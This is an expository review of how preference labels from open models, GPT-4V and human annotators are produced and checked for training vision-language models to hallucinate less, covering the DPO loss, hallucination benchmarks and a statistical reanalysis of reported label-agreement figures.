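# Labels for visual hallucination from open models, GPT-4V and human annotators: accuracy, cost and training results

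## Preference labels for visual hallucination and how their effects are measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. A visual hallucination is a statement in a VLM's response that the image contradicts or does not support. In 2023 even the strongest models produced them routinely. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input.

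One remedy is to train the model to prefer the more faithful of two responses to the same image, using a label on each pair that marks which response that is. The labels are the only source of this information in training, so it matters who or what supplies them.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares two models' captions for the same photograph. One caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", is true. The other, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", is fluent and plausible, but there is no bench. CIDEr, a standard metric that scores captions by their similarity to human-written ones, rated the second caption higher (0.87 against 0.54).

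The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts visual hallucinations into wrong or nonexistent objects (clouds in a cloudless sky), wrong attributes (blossoms of the wrong color) and wrong relations (bystanders who are in the picture but are wrongly described as watching someone). When annotators corrected model responses for *RLHF-V*, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. A test for nonexistent objects alone would therefore miss more than half of what these annotators corrected.

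Leaving something out does not count as a hallucination. Bai and colleagues justify this with evidence that human judges care more about correctness than about specificity, although Rohrbach and colleagues note that visually impaired users differ on whether they want coverage or correctness. Because omissions are not counted, a model can lower its measured hallucination rate by saying less.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

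A preference pair consists of an input $x$ (the image and the prompt), a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. "Preferred" here means roughly "more faithful". In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) told crowdworkers to pick the response with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when the two responses tied on hallucinations.

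Sun and colleagues then fitted a separate reward model to these choices and used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Most later work takes a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for text-only language models. DPO needs no separate reward model. It minimizes one loss directly on the pairs:

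$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labeled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model before preference training. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, so the loss falls when the preferred response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

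The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference. The larger $\beta$ is, the smaller the shift in probabilities needed to make the loss small, and once the loss is small, training changes the model less. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses, the gap between the two log ratios must reach 20 before the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 4 is enough.

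The two captions above can serve as a preference pair. At the first training step, the model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the update is equally strong whether the label is right or wrong. With the right label, the update raises the probability of the caption without the bench and lowers the probability of the caption with it. Because the loss has no term for whether the bench exists, a wrong label, which swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, reverses the update and pushes the model toward inventing benches.

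A wrong label can do more harm as training proceeds. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $y_w$ is the response labeled as better, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\hat r(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio of $y$'s probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. The weight grows when the model's ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible if the labels are right, since it concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. But suppose that other, correctly labeled pairs have already taught the model to favor the faithful caption by a margin of 2. A correct label on this pair then has a weight of 0.12, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

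A model can also learn the wrong thing from a correct label. *RLHF-V* divides the difference between two responses into the behavior people prefer, shallow features that correlate with it, and random variation in wording. Standard DPO acts on the probability of the whole response, so it reinforces all three. The faithful caption in the example has eight words and the other has twelve. A model that trains on many such pairs may learn to write less, and look more faithful only because its responses are shorter.

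### The label sources and the question they raise

The labeler is the person or model that decides which response is preferred. Sun and colleagues had people label 10,000 comparisons. Yu and colleagues also used people for *RLHF-V*, but their annotators rewrote the faulty passages instead of choosing between two finished responses. Human labeling has continued, for instance in *MM-RLHF* (2025), a preference dataset that covers a much wider range of tasks. GPT-4V supplied the labels for VLFeedback, the dataset used to train Silkie. For *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues used open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labeled responses from the smaller LLaVA 1.5 7B, and in a second experiment OmniLMM 12B labeled its own responses.

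It is not obvious that people label most accurately, followed by GPT-4V and then open models, or that the models trained on their labels rank in the same order. GPT-4V hallucinated in nearly half of the responses that people checked, which raises doubts about it as a judge of hallucination, although judging one statement is easier than writing a page without hallucinating. The DPO loss also depends on every difference between the two responses in a pair, so equally accurate labels could produce quite different models. We need to measure the labels and the trained models separately to find out whether more accurate labels produce models that hallucinate less, and whether any improvement is worth the price of the labels.

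### Tests of the trained models

Of the main tests, CHAIR, Object HalBench and half of AMBER evaluate free descriptions, while POPE and the other half of AMBER evaluate yes/no answers. MMHal-Bench consists of open questions, many of which need only a short answer, and MHumanEval mixes these questions with descriptions.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those people annotated in the image. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, one of which is absent, so its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and it counts toward CHAIR<sub>s</sub>. The metric covers only the 80 object types in COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs.

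CHAIR is also sensitive to the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the captions grew by about 40%. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still reports the metric, for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIR figures from different papers are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match.

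Object HalBench applies the same kind of comparison to detailed descriptions of COCO images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues added eight differently worded prompts to make the result more stable. They report a response-level hallucination rate, the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination (corresponding to CHAIR<sub>s</sub>), and a mention-level rate, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated (corresponding to CHAIR<sub>i</sub>).

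MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions on topics such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the picture. They picked questions that made an early LLaVA model hallucinate. Text-only GPT-4 scores the answers using a list of object names and a human-written answer instead of the image. Researchers disagree about how reliable GPT-4 is as a scorer here, and Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive answers can score well.

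MHumanEval takes 50 samples from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench, and people judge the responses. This makes it the most direct of these tests, and the only one in which a person checks long descriptions for any kind of hallucination. But with only 146 samples and a hallucination rate around 45%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that they differ.

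*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) annotates 1,004 images and builds two tests on them. One prompts the model with "Describe this image". Its scores include the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image (CHAIR), the share of responses with a hallucination (Hal) and the share of annotated objects that the response mentions (Cover). Cover helps identify models that improve their other scores by saying less. It also helps in interpreting Hal, because a response that mentions more has more chances to contain at least one error. GPT-4V, for example, had a higher Hal than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it also had a higher Cover (67.1% against 49.4%) and a lower CHAIR (4.6% against 5.5%).

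The other half of AMBER consists of yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. *RLAIF-V* (Yu et al.) reports results only for this half, and *Attention Reallocation* (2025) only for the description half. An "AMBER result" can come from either half, and the two halves measure different things.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists only of questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from objects common in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The last selection is meant to be the hardest. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) warns that the method for extracting "yes" or "no" from a model's output can affect the score.

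Both yes/no tests report precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of the first two), but POPE treats "yes" as the positive answer, while AMBER treats "no" as positive. Early LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of POPE's random-selection questions, which gave it a recall of 99.8%. Its recall on AMBER was 21.0%. F1 alone can also be misleading. MultiModal-GPT, another early VLM, had an F1 of 66.7% on the same POPE questions, although its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than chance.

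According to Yu and colleagues in *RLHF-V* and to Sun and colleagues, a yes/no test does not predict very well what a model does when it describes a picture freely. AMBER's results support this. CogVLM hallucinated in 23.6% of its descriptions and InstructBLIP in 38.2%, yet InstructBLIP had the higher yes/no accuracy (76.5% against 69.0%). Since users mostly read free text, the description tests deserve more weight where the two kinds of test conflict.

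### What "accurate" means for a label

Researchers use the word for at least three quantities, and a labeler can do well on one and poorly on another.

Claim-level precision and recall measure a labeler that judges one claim at a time, where a claim is a single checkable statement such as "the woman is sitting on a bench". Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the labeler rejects. The formulas are the same as in the yes/no tests, but here they measure the labeler rather than the model in training.

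Strict accuracy is the share of correct labels among pairs in which one response is better than the other. For a labeler that always makes a choice, 100% minus strict accuracy is the flip rate, the probability that the label favors the worse response. This is the error in the bench example, so the flip rate is the quantity most directly tied to what DPO learns.

A labeler that judges individual claims poorly can still have high strict accuracy. Suppose a labeler never rejects a true claim but misses each false claim half the time. As in *RLAIF-V*, it prefers the response with fewer rejected claims and discards ties. If one response contains four false claims and the other contains one, about 96% of the remaining labels will be correct. If the counts are two and one, the figure drops to 80%. Strict accuracy therefore depends on how much the two responses differ as well as on the labeler.

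Pair agreement is the share of labeled pairs in which human checkers accept the labeler's choice. *RLAIF-V* (Yu et al.) counts a choice as accepted when the preferred response is at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count in the labeler's favor. If a fraction $t$ of the pairs are ties and the labeler's accuracy on the remaining pairs (strict accuracy) is $a$, then pair agreement is $t + (1-t)a$. With 40% ties and a strict accuracy of 80%, pair agreement is 88%. Random choices on the same pairs would average 70%.

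## How open models, GPT-4V and people produce the labels

The main preference datasets differ in who judges the responses and what the labeler sees. RLAIF-V uses an open model to check single claims, while VLFeedback uses GPT-4V to rate whole responses. HA-DPO combines text-only GPT-4 with image annotations that people wrote years earlier for other purposes. RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF used people to compare the responses with the image.

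### Open models check one claim at a time

The simplest way to use an open model as a labeler is to give it the image and a whole response and ask for a score. Yu and colleagues tried this in *RLAIF-V* and got poor labels. A long response mixes true and false statements, and a weak labeler struggles to judge them all at once. Their pipeline therefore splits the judgment into yes/no questions, which are easier to answer.

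The model in training first writes several responses to the same image and prompt, called on-policy responses. Only the random seed changes between them, so they tend to share a style and differ mainly in what they claim. Some of the prompts are RLHF-V's image-description prompts, and the rest come from seven public datasets that include everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and text in images.

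A language model then splits each response into claims, using the prompt and the response but not the image. Its instructions are to rewrite each fact as a self-contained sentence and leave out opinions, so a remark such as "the scene feels peaceful" should have no effect on the label. It also turns each claim into a question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B for both tasks, after training it on 2,000 examples from the larger Llama 3 70B.

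Only now does the labeler come in. It receives the image and one question, and the pipeline reads off two probabilities: $p_{\text{yes}}$, the probability that the answer is "Yes" or "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$, the same for "No" or "no". A claim $c$ counts as rejected if $p_{\text{no}}$ is the larger of the two. The score of a response $y$ is minus the number of its rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \big|\{c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}\big|$$

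Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response. For example, four responses with scores of 0, −1, −1 and −3 give five usable pairs and one tie. To save training time, Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt, chosen at random.

The photograph, responses and probabilities in this example are invented. The photograph shows a woman in a red coat talking on a cell phone, with a handbag over her shoulder. There is no bench or dog.

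- Response A: "A woman in a red coat is talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. There is a dog beside her."
- Response B: "A woman in a red coat is talking on a cell phone. She has a handbag over her shoulder."

| Claim | Response | True? | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is wearing a red coat | A and B | Yes | 0.45 | 0.52 | Yes |
| The woman is talking on a cell phone | A and B | Yes | 0.96 | 0.03 | No |
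| The woman is sitting on a bench | A | No | 0.12 | 0.86 | Yes |
| There is a dog beside the woman | A | No | 0.58 | 0.40 | No |
| The woman has a handbag over her shoulder | B | Yes | 0.81 | 0.17 | No |

The two probabilities add up to slightly less than 1 because the labeler gives some probability to other words. Response A has two rejected claims and a score of −2, while B has one and a score of −1. B correctly becomes the preferred response, even though the labeler misjudged two of the five claims.

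The error about the coat lowers both scores equally because both responses make that claim, so it doesn't affect the label. Responses sampled from one model probably repeat many claims, so more of the labeler's errors can cancel in this way. Missing the dog narrowed the gap between the scores. If the labeler had also missed the bench, both scores would have been −1 and the pair would have dropped out. A wrong label would have required two more errors, such as missing the bench and rejecting the handbag.

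The score doesn't depend on how confident the labeler is, so the coat, with a $p_{\text{no}}$ of 0.52, counts as much as the bench, with 0.86. True claims don't improve the score, so a response can do well by claiming little. Yu and colleagues tried dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims, which changes some of the choices. For example, a response with two of its ten claims rejected (20%) then ranks above one with one of its three claims rejected (33%), even though it has more rejected claims. They kept the count, whose choices human checkers accepted more often.

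The count favors short responses, so Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short. This brings the average length difference between preferred and rejected responses below one word, but a single pair can still be uneven (response B is four words shorter than A). A response can also win at equal length by making vaguer claims, since "some vehicles" is less likely to be wrong than "three taxis".

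The process runs for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. In each round, the latest version of the model writes new responses, so the labels reflect its current mistakes. Each prompt yields at most two pairs, so the four rounds produce at most 32,000 pairs.

When OmniLMM 12B acted as its own labeler, Yu and colleagues used a version without preference training. They mention in *RLHF-V* that they built the released version with the RLHF-V method, so using it would have brought the influence of human labels into an experiment meant to avoid them.

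### GPT-4V rates whole responses

VLFeedback, from *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), uses many more prompts and a much simpler judging step. Its 80,258 prompts come from nine datasets and cover about 65,000 different images. More than half come from two datasets that ChatGPT or GPT-4 generated from text descriptions of images. The rest include medical images, documents and logos, and deliberately misleading questions.

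For each prompt, Li and colleagues collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 12, about 321,000 responses in total. The pool includes GPT-4V itself, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-RLHF and InstructBLIP, and Qwen-VL-Chat, the model that became Silkie after training. Most of the responses are therefore off-policy, and the two responses in a pair can differ a lot in style as well as accuracy.

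GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the responses and written guidelines. It rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gives a reason for each rating. On the faithfulness scale, 1 means "significantly inaccurate", 3 means moderately faithful with possible subtle inaccuracies, and 5 means "highly faithful". The scale does not tie ratings to a number of errors, so GPT-4V must judge how much a wrong color matters compared with an invented person.

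Li and colleagues average the three ratings and rank the four responses by the result. Four responses form six pairs, so the dataset could yield about 480,000 pairs before ties are removed.

Faithfulness makes up only a third of the average, so the label on a VLFeedback pair reflects general quality, not just hallucination. Suppose one response gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, another gets 3 and 4, and both get 5 for ethics. The first is preferred because it averages 4.33 and the second 4.00, even though GPT-4V rated the first less faithful. If the first had scored 4 for helpfulness, the two would have tied and the pair would have been left out of the data.

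The ethics rating seldom matters much, since 10 of the 12 models averaged at least 4.75 on it. Helpfulness therefore has about as much influence as faithfulness. These two ratings are also hard to separate, because their distributions look alike and Li and colleagues suspect that a response's apparent helpfulness affects the faithfulness rating GPT-4V gives it.

They publish the full ratings for two pairs on which all their human annotators disagreed with GPT-4V. One prompt asks whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall, and the other asks for the main objects in a picture of a barn.

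| Response | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no such clock | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | Preferred |
| There is such a clock, on the right | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | Rejected |
| A long description of two cows in a barn | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | Preferred |
| One sentence: a cow and a calf in a barn | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | Rejected |

The annotators say the clock is there. GPT-4V missed it, and this one error reversed the label. In the barn picture, the annotators found hallucinations in the long description, such as tags on the cows' ears. GPT-4V listed the tags as a strength when explaining its helpfulness rating. It flagged the description's false claim that the picture is black and white, but took off only a few points.

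The two examples also show that GPT-4V applied the helpfulness scale inconsistently. It called the answer about the clock false but still gave it full marks for helpfulness. It gave the one-sentence answer about the barn the lowest mark for helpfulness because, according to GPT-4V, there was no calf. A supposed visual error lowered one rating for the clock answer and two for the barn answer.

Another problem is that GPT-4V rates its own responses. They averaged 4.70 across the three scales, while those of the runner-up, LLaVA-1.5 13B, averaged 3.98. Some of this lead is surely real, since GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, but Li and colleagues concede that it may favor its own characteristics and detailed answers. If all models are equally likely to be drawn, about one pair in six contains a response from GPT-4V. In most of those pairs, training on the label probably pushes the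 model to write more like GPT-4V, however the two responses differ in faithfulness.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the dataset, which has over 82,000 prompts and still uses no human annotation.

### GPT-4 checks descriptions against human annotations

HA-DPO (hallucination-aware direct preference optimization) gets its labels from a model that doesn't receive the images. Its only information about each image is a set of descriptions written by people. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes 2,000 images and their descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images in which people have described many separate regions. A typical description is "the woman is wearing goggles", with the region's coordinates.

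First, a VLM describes the image in detail. GPT-4 then receives the region descriptions and the VLM's description as a numbered list of sentences. It marks each sentence as hallucinated, correct or impossible to judge, gives a reason, and rewrites the hallucinated sentences to agree with the annotations. The corrected description becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

This method's weakness is that the annotations are incomplete. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a VLM describes skiers on a snowy slope with trees in the background and clouds in a blue sky. GPT-4 marks the trees, sky and clouds as hallucinations because no region description mentions them, though they could still be in the image. It also counts the snow-covered slope as unmentioned, although it had accepted the first sentence partly because the annotations mention skiers on a snowy hill.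 The instructions let GPT-4 abstain only on subjective matters such as atmosphere or style.

A true statement can therefore end up in the rejected response, and the corrected version may leave it out. In the ski example, the corrected description no longer mentions the trees or the sky. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when they used GPT-4 in a similar way to evaluate models, and they had people add missing facts for the 200 images in that test. They do not describe doing this for the training images.

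Correction also makes the two responses differ in style, since one now contains sentences by GPT-4 and the other is entirely the VLM's. To prevent the model from learning this difference, GPT-4 rewrites both versions three times, with instructions not to change or add details. The 2,000 images thus yield 6,000 preferred and 6,000 rejected descriptions. GPT-4 also converts descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, which adds about 10,000 pairs and brings the total to about 16,000.

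Rewriting makes the style more similar, but some other differences remain. In the ski example, the first rewrite of the hallucinated description has 83 words, and that of the corrected one has 38. GPT-4 also embellishes despite its instructions, making the trees "lush" and the skier at the top stand "confidently". Zhao and colleagues describe no further check of the rewritten text.

The labels combine human and machine work. People annotated what was in the images but did not read the responses. GPT-4, which did not have the images, compared the responses with those annotations to decide what was false. The labels' accuracy therefore depends on how complete the annotations are and how well GPT-4 compares two texts.

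*RLAIF-V* classifies HA-DPO's feedback as "Rule", Silkie's as "GPT-4V" and RLHF-V's as "Human". It uses "Rule" only for methods that build pairs by a fixed recipe, such as distorting the image, editing a response or pairing a strong model with a weak one. HA-DPO always ranks the edited description above the original, so no one has to compare two finished responses.

The term "Rule" is somewhat misleading, because HA-DPO's method works only if GPT-4 has found the hallucinations correctly. RLHF-V also prefers the corrected response to the original, but it is listed as "Human" because people make the corrections. By that logic, HA-DPO would be listed under GPT-4, with help from human annotators. Results listed under "Rule" therefore don't show how well training works without a labeler.

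Other projects combine proprietary and open models. According to Yu and colleagues, HSA-DPO used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to detect hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions, and the results were used to train a separate detector with 40 billion parameters. A second model then rewrote the faulty sentences. In FGAIF, ChatGPT split the responses into parts and classified them, and the open model LLaVA 1.5 13B supplied the scores. A proprietary model can thus handle the language work while an open one makes the visual judgment, or an open model can learn to make that judgment from a proprietary one.

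### People choose between responses or correct them

LLaVA-RLHF uses the more traditional form of human feedback. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 conversations about images and had their own model write alternative versions of the last response, after ordinary fine-tuning but before preference training. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two responses, and chose the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied.

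Even these labels cover more than visual hallucination. The instructions define a hallucination as an inaccuracy that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, so a mistake about history could also decide which of two responses a worker chooses. Under the same instructions, workers consider whether the assistant expresses uncertainty honestly. The finished dataset mixes choices about hallucinations with tie-breaking choices about helpfulness, and a single reward model learned from both.

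The crowdworkers' choices also affect the final model less directly than labels do in DPO, because they train a reward model rather than the final model itself. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored new responses to about 72,000 prompts. In early experiments it sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues gave it additional facts, such as five human-written captions for each COCO image, and added penalties for long responses and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. LLaVA-RLHF's performance therefore reflects these additions as well as the 10,000 human choices.

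In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues raise another objection to choices between whole responses: when each response has several errors, annotators usually cannot agree on which is better overall. In their example, two responses describe a picture of a clock tower. One gives the time as 11:50, puts clock faces on every side of the tower and describes the flags as orange and pink. The other gives the time as about 11:20, puts the flags in the wrong corner and mentions people who are not there.

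A clear choice would not help much either, because the clock shows 15:26 and both responses give the wrong time. If an annotator preferred the second response, DPO would train the model to favor its wrong time over the first one's.

Yu and colleagues therefore had annotators correct the responses. They took some prompts from an existing dataset and had GPT-4 generate others that asked for image descriptions, for a total of 1,400. They then collected responses from Muffin, the VLM they built RLHF-V on. Annotators replaced each hallucinated segment with a correct one and left the rest unchanged. For the clock tower, they changed both times to 15:26 and corrected the flags. The edited text became the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

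The 1,400 annotated responses in RLHF-V average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, which gives roughly 3,700 corrections in total. Each correction shows where the error is and what should replace it, while a choice between two responses shows only which one the annotator preferred. The amount of information in LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 labels and RLHF-V's 1,400 therefore can't be compared by count alone.

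Corrections also keep the two responses in a pair nearly identical outside the edited segments, so there are fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. RLHF-V makes further use of this with a variant of DPO that gives the corrected segments more weight. It replaces the log probability of a response in the DPO loss with a weighted average over its tokens (words or parts of words):

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in U} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

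Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the input and the tokens before it. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If 8 of a response's 64 tokens are in corrected segments, they carry about 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%. Dividing by $N$ prevents the length of a response from affecting its score.

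Annotators can also mark errors without correcting them. An earlier project by Gunjal and colleagues used such marks to train a model to avoid the marked passages. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues criticize this as incomplete because the model learns what to avoid but not what to write instead.

The public RLHF-V dataset appears to be larger and more varied than the one used in the original experiments. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 human labels instead of 1,400. *RLAIF-V* reports that only 38.7% of the responses in the public dataset came from Muffin, with 28.8% from the first LLaVA model and the rest from three other VLMs. A later study that trains on "RLHF-V data" may therefore not be using the original 1,400 examples.

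The unit in the last column of the table below varies by dataset, because a label can be a choice, a set of ratings or a corrected response.

| Dataset | Labeler | What the labeler sees | Unit judged | Who wrote the responses | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B or OmniLMM 12B | Image and one yes/no question | Claim | The model in training | At most 32,000 pairs from 16,000 prompts |
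| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | Image, prompt and responses | Whole response, on three scales | 12 models, including GPT-4V | About 321,000 rated responses to 80,258 prompts |
| HA-DPO | Text-only GPT-4, relying on human annotations | Region descriptions and the response, but no image | Sentence | A VLM, with corrections and rewriting by GPT-4 | About 16,000 pairs from 2,000 images |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Image, conversation and two responses | Whole response | The model in training, before reinforcement learning | 10,000 choices |
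| RLHF-V | Human annotators | Image, prompt and one response | Segment | Muffin, with human corrections | 1,400 corrected responses in the original experiments |

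## Human checks of the labels

Each of the three projects that used a model as the labeler also had people check a sample of its labels. The results are not directly comparable, because the checkers did not all answer the same question and they looked at different kinds of responses. The figures are higher for the open model. In *RLAIF-V*, people accepted 96.7% of the labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B and 92.3% of the GPT-4V labels in VLFeedback. In *Silkie*, people agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time.

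| Labels checked | Labeler and method | What people judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B, number of rejected claims | Is the preferred response at least as good? | Not stated | 96.7% |
| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B, number of rejected claims | Same | Not stated | 90.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Open model, share of claims rejected | Same | Not stated | 83.3% |
| RLAIF-V | Open model, one score for the whole response | Same | Not stated | 66.7% |
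| VLFeedback, checked for *RLAIF-V* | GPT-4V, three ratings | Same | Not stated | 92.3% |
| VLFeedback, checked for *Silkie* | GPT-4V, three ratings | Which response is better overall? | 100 comparisons, three annotators | 83.1% |
| HA-DPO | Text-only GPT-4, sentence by sentence | Is the sentence a hallucination? | 20 images, about 250 sentences | Precision 88.81%, recall 89.43% |

### How ties raise the RLAIF-V figures

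*RLAIF-V* counts ties as agreement, so pair agreement is $A = t + (1-t)a$, where $t$ is the share of ties and $a$ is the accuracy on the remaining pairs. Random labels have $a = 1/2$ and therefore reach an agreement of $(1+t)/2$.

Yu and colleagues do not report the tie rate, $t$. If it were one third, random labels would reach 66.7%, the same as the open model when it scored whole responses. The model's scores would then contain no information about which response was better. Solving the formula for strict accuracy gives $a = (A-t)/(1-t)$, which the table below applies to all five figures using assumed tie rates.

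| Labels | Pair agreement | Strict accuracy if $t$ = 1/4 | If $t$ = 1/3 | If $t$ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, number of rejected claims | 96.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| OmniLMM 12B, number of rejected claims | 90.0% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| Open model, share of claims rejected | 83.3% | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| Open model, whole responses | 66.7% | 56% | 50% | 33% |

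The differences between labelers grow as the tie rate rises. At a tie rate of one third, the flip rate is 5% for the 34B labeler and 15% for the 12B one, although their pair agreement differs by less than seven points.

The tie rate may differ between rows because each method produces different pairs. Both responses in an RLAIF-V pair come from the same model and often share the same errors, while those in a VLFeedback pair usually come from different models. If VLFeedback had no ties, GPT-4V's strict accuracy would be 92.3%. The 34B labeler would still be more accurate unless ties made up more than 57% of its pairs.

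Yu and colleagues counted ties in GPT-4's judgments of 100 sampled pairs of responses from six models on MMHal-Bench, and found that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score in 34 pairs. The same check on their own benchmark, RefoMB, found only 9 ties. In RefoMB, GPT-4 compares two responses directly, using a detailed description of the image. These are GPT-4's ties, not people's, but they show how much the rate can vary with the questions and the scoring method.

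An earlier version of *RLAIF-V* reports a "pairwise accuracy" of 70.0% for ranking by the number of rejected claims and 58.0% for ranking by the share of claims rejected. The later version replaces these figures with 96.7% and 83.3% and calls the measure human agreement. The training results beside them did not change, so both versions probably describe the same labels.

Ties could explain the gap. If "pairwise accuracy" is the percentage of all pairs in which people found the preferred response strictly better, then the difference consists of ties, which make up 26.7% of the pairs for the number and 25.3% for the share. These two rates are close, which supports this reading. Strict accuracy would then be about 95% for the number and 78% for the share.

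However, the earlier version does not define the term, so 70.0% could itself be the strict accuracy. Ties would then have to make up 89% of the pairs under one rule and 60% under the other. There is no obvious reason for the rules to differ so much in their share of ties, so the first reading is more likely. The flip rate is about 5% on the first reading and 30% on the second. Yu and colleagues may also have repeated the check with new pairs, in which case the two sets of figures can't be combined.

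The share of all pairs whose labels favor the worse response is 100% minus pair agreement, whatever the tie rate. This is 3.3% for the 34B labeler, 7.7% for GPT-4V and 10.0% for the 12B labeler. Ties reduce the amount of useful training data. If a quarter of the 34B labeler's pairs were ties, only about 72% of its pairs would teach the model to prefer the more faithful response. The labels on the tied pairs could only reinforce differences unrelated to faithfulness.

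### The size of the RLAIF-V sample

Yu and colleagues don't report how many pairs their percentages are based on. The number seems to have been small, because all four figures for open models match whole numbers of pairs out of 30 (29, 27, 25 and 20). A sample of fewer than 30 pairs could not produce 96.7%.

Larger samples can also produce these percentages, but are less likely to. With 60 pairs, all four counts would have to be even, which happens by chance about once in 16 times. With 300 pairs, all four would have to be multiples of 10, which happens about once in 10,000 times. GPT-4V's 92.3% is not a multiple of 1/30, so that check must have used a different number of pairs. Both 24 out of 26 and 36 out of 39 would fit.

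If the 34B labeler's figure is 29 out of 30, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 83% to 99%, which includes GPT-4V's 92.3% and the 12B labeler's 90.0%. Two more rejected pairs would have put the 34B labeler level with the 12B one. The check therefore can't show that the 34B labeler is more accurate than either GPT-4V or the 12B labeler.

The human check supports splitting responses into claims. If both methods were equally good, a difference as large as that between 29 and 20 accepted pairs would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for counting rejected claims instead of using their share is weaker, because a difference as large as that between 29 and 25 would arise by chance about 20% of the time.

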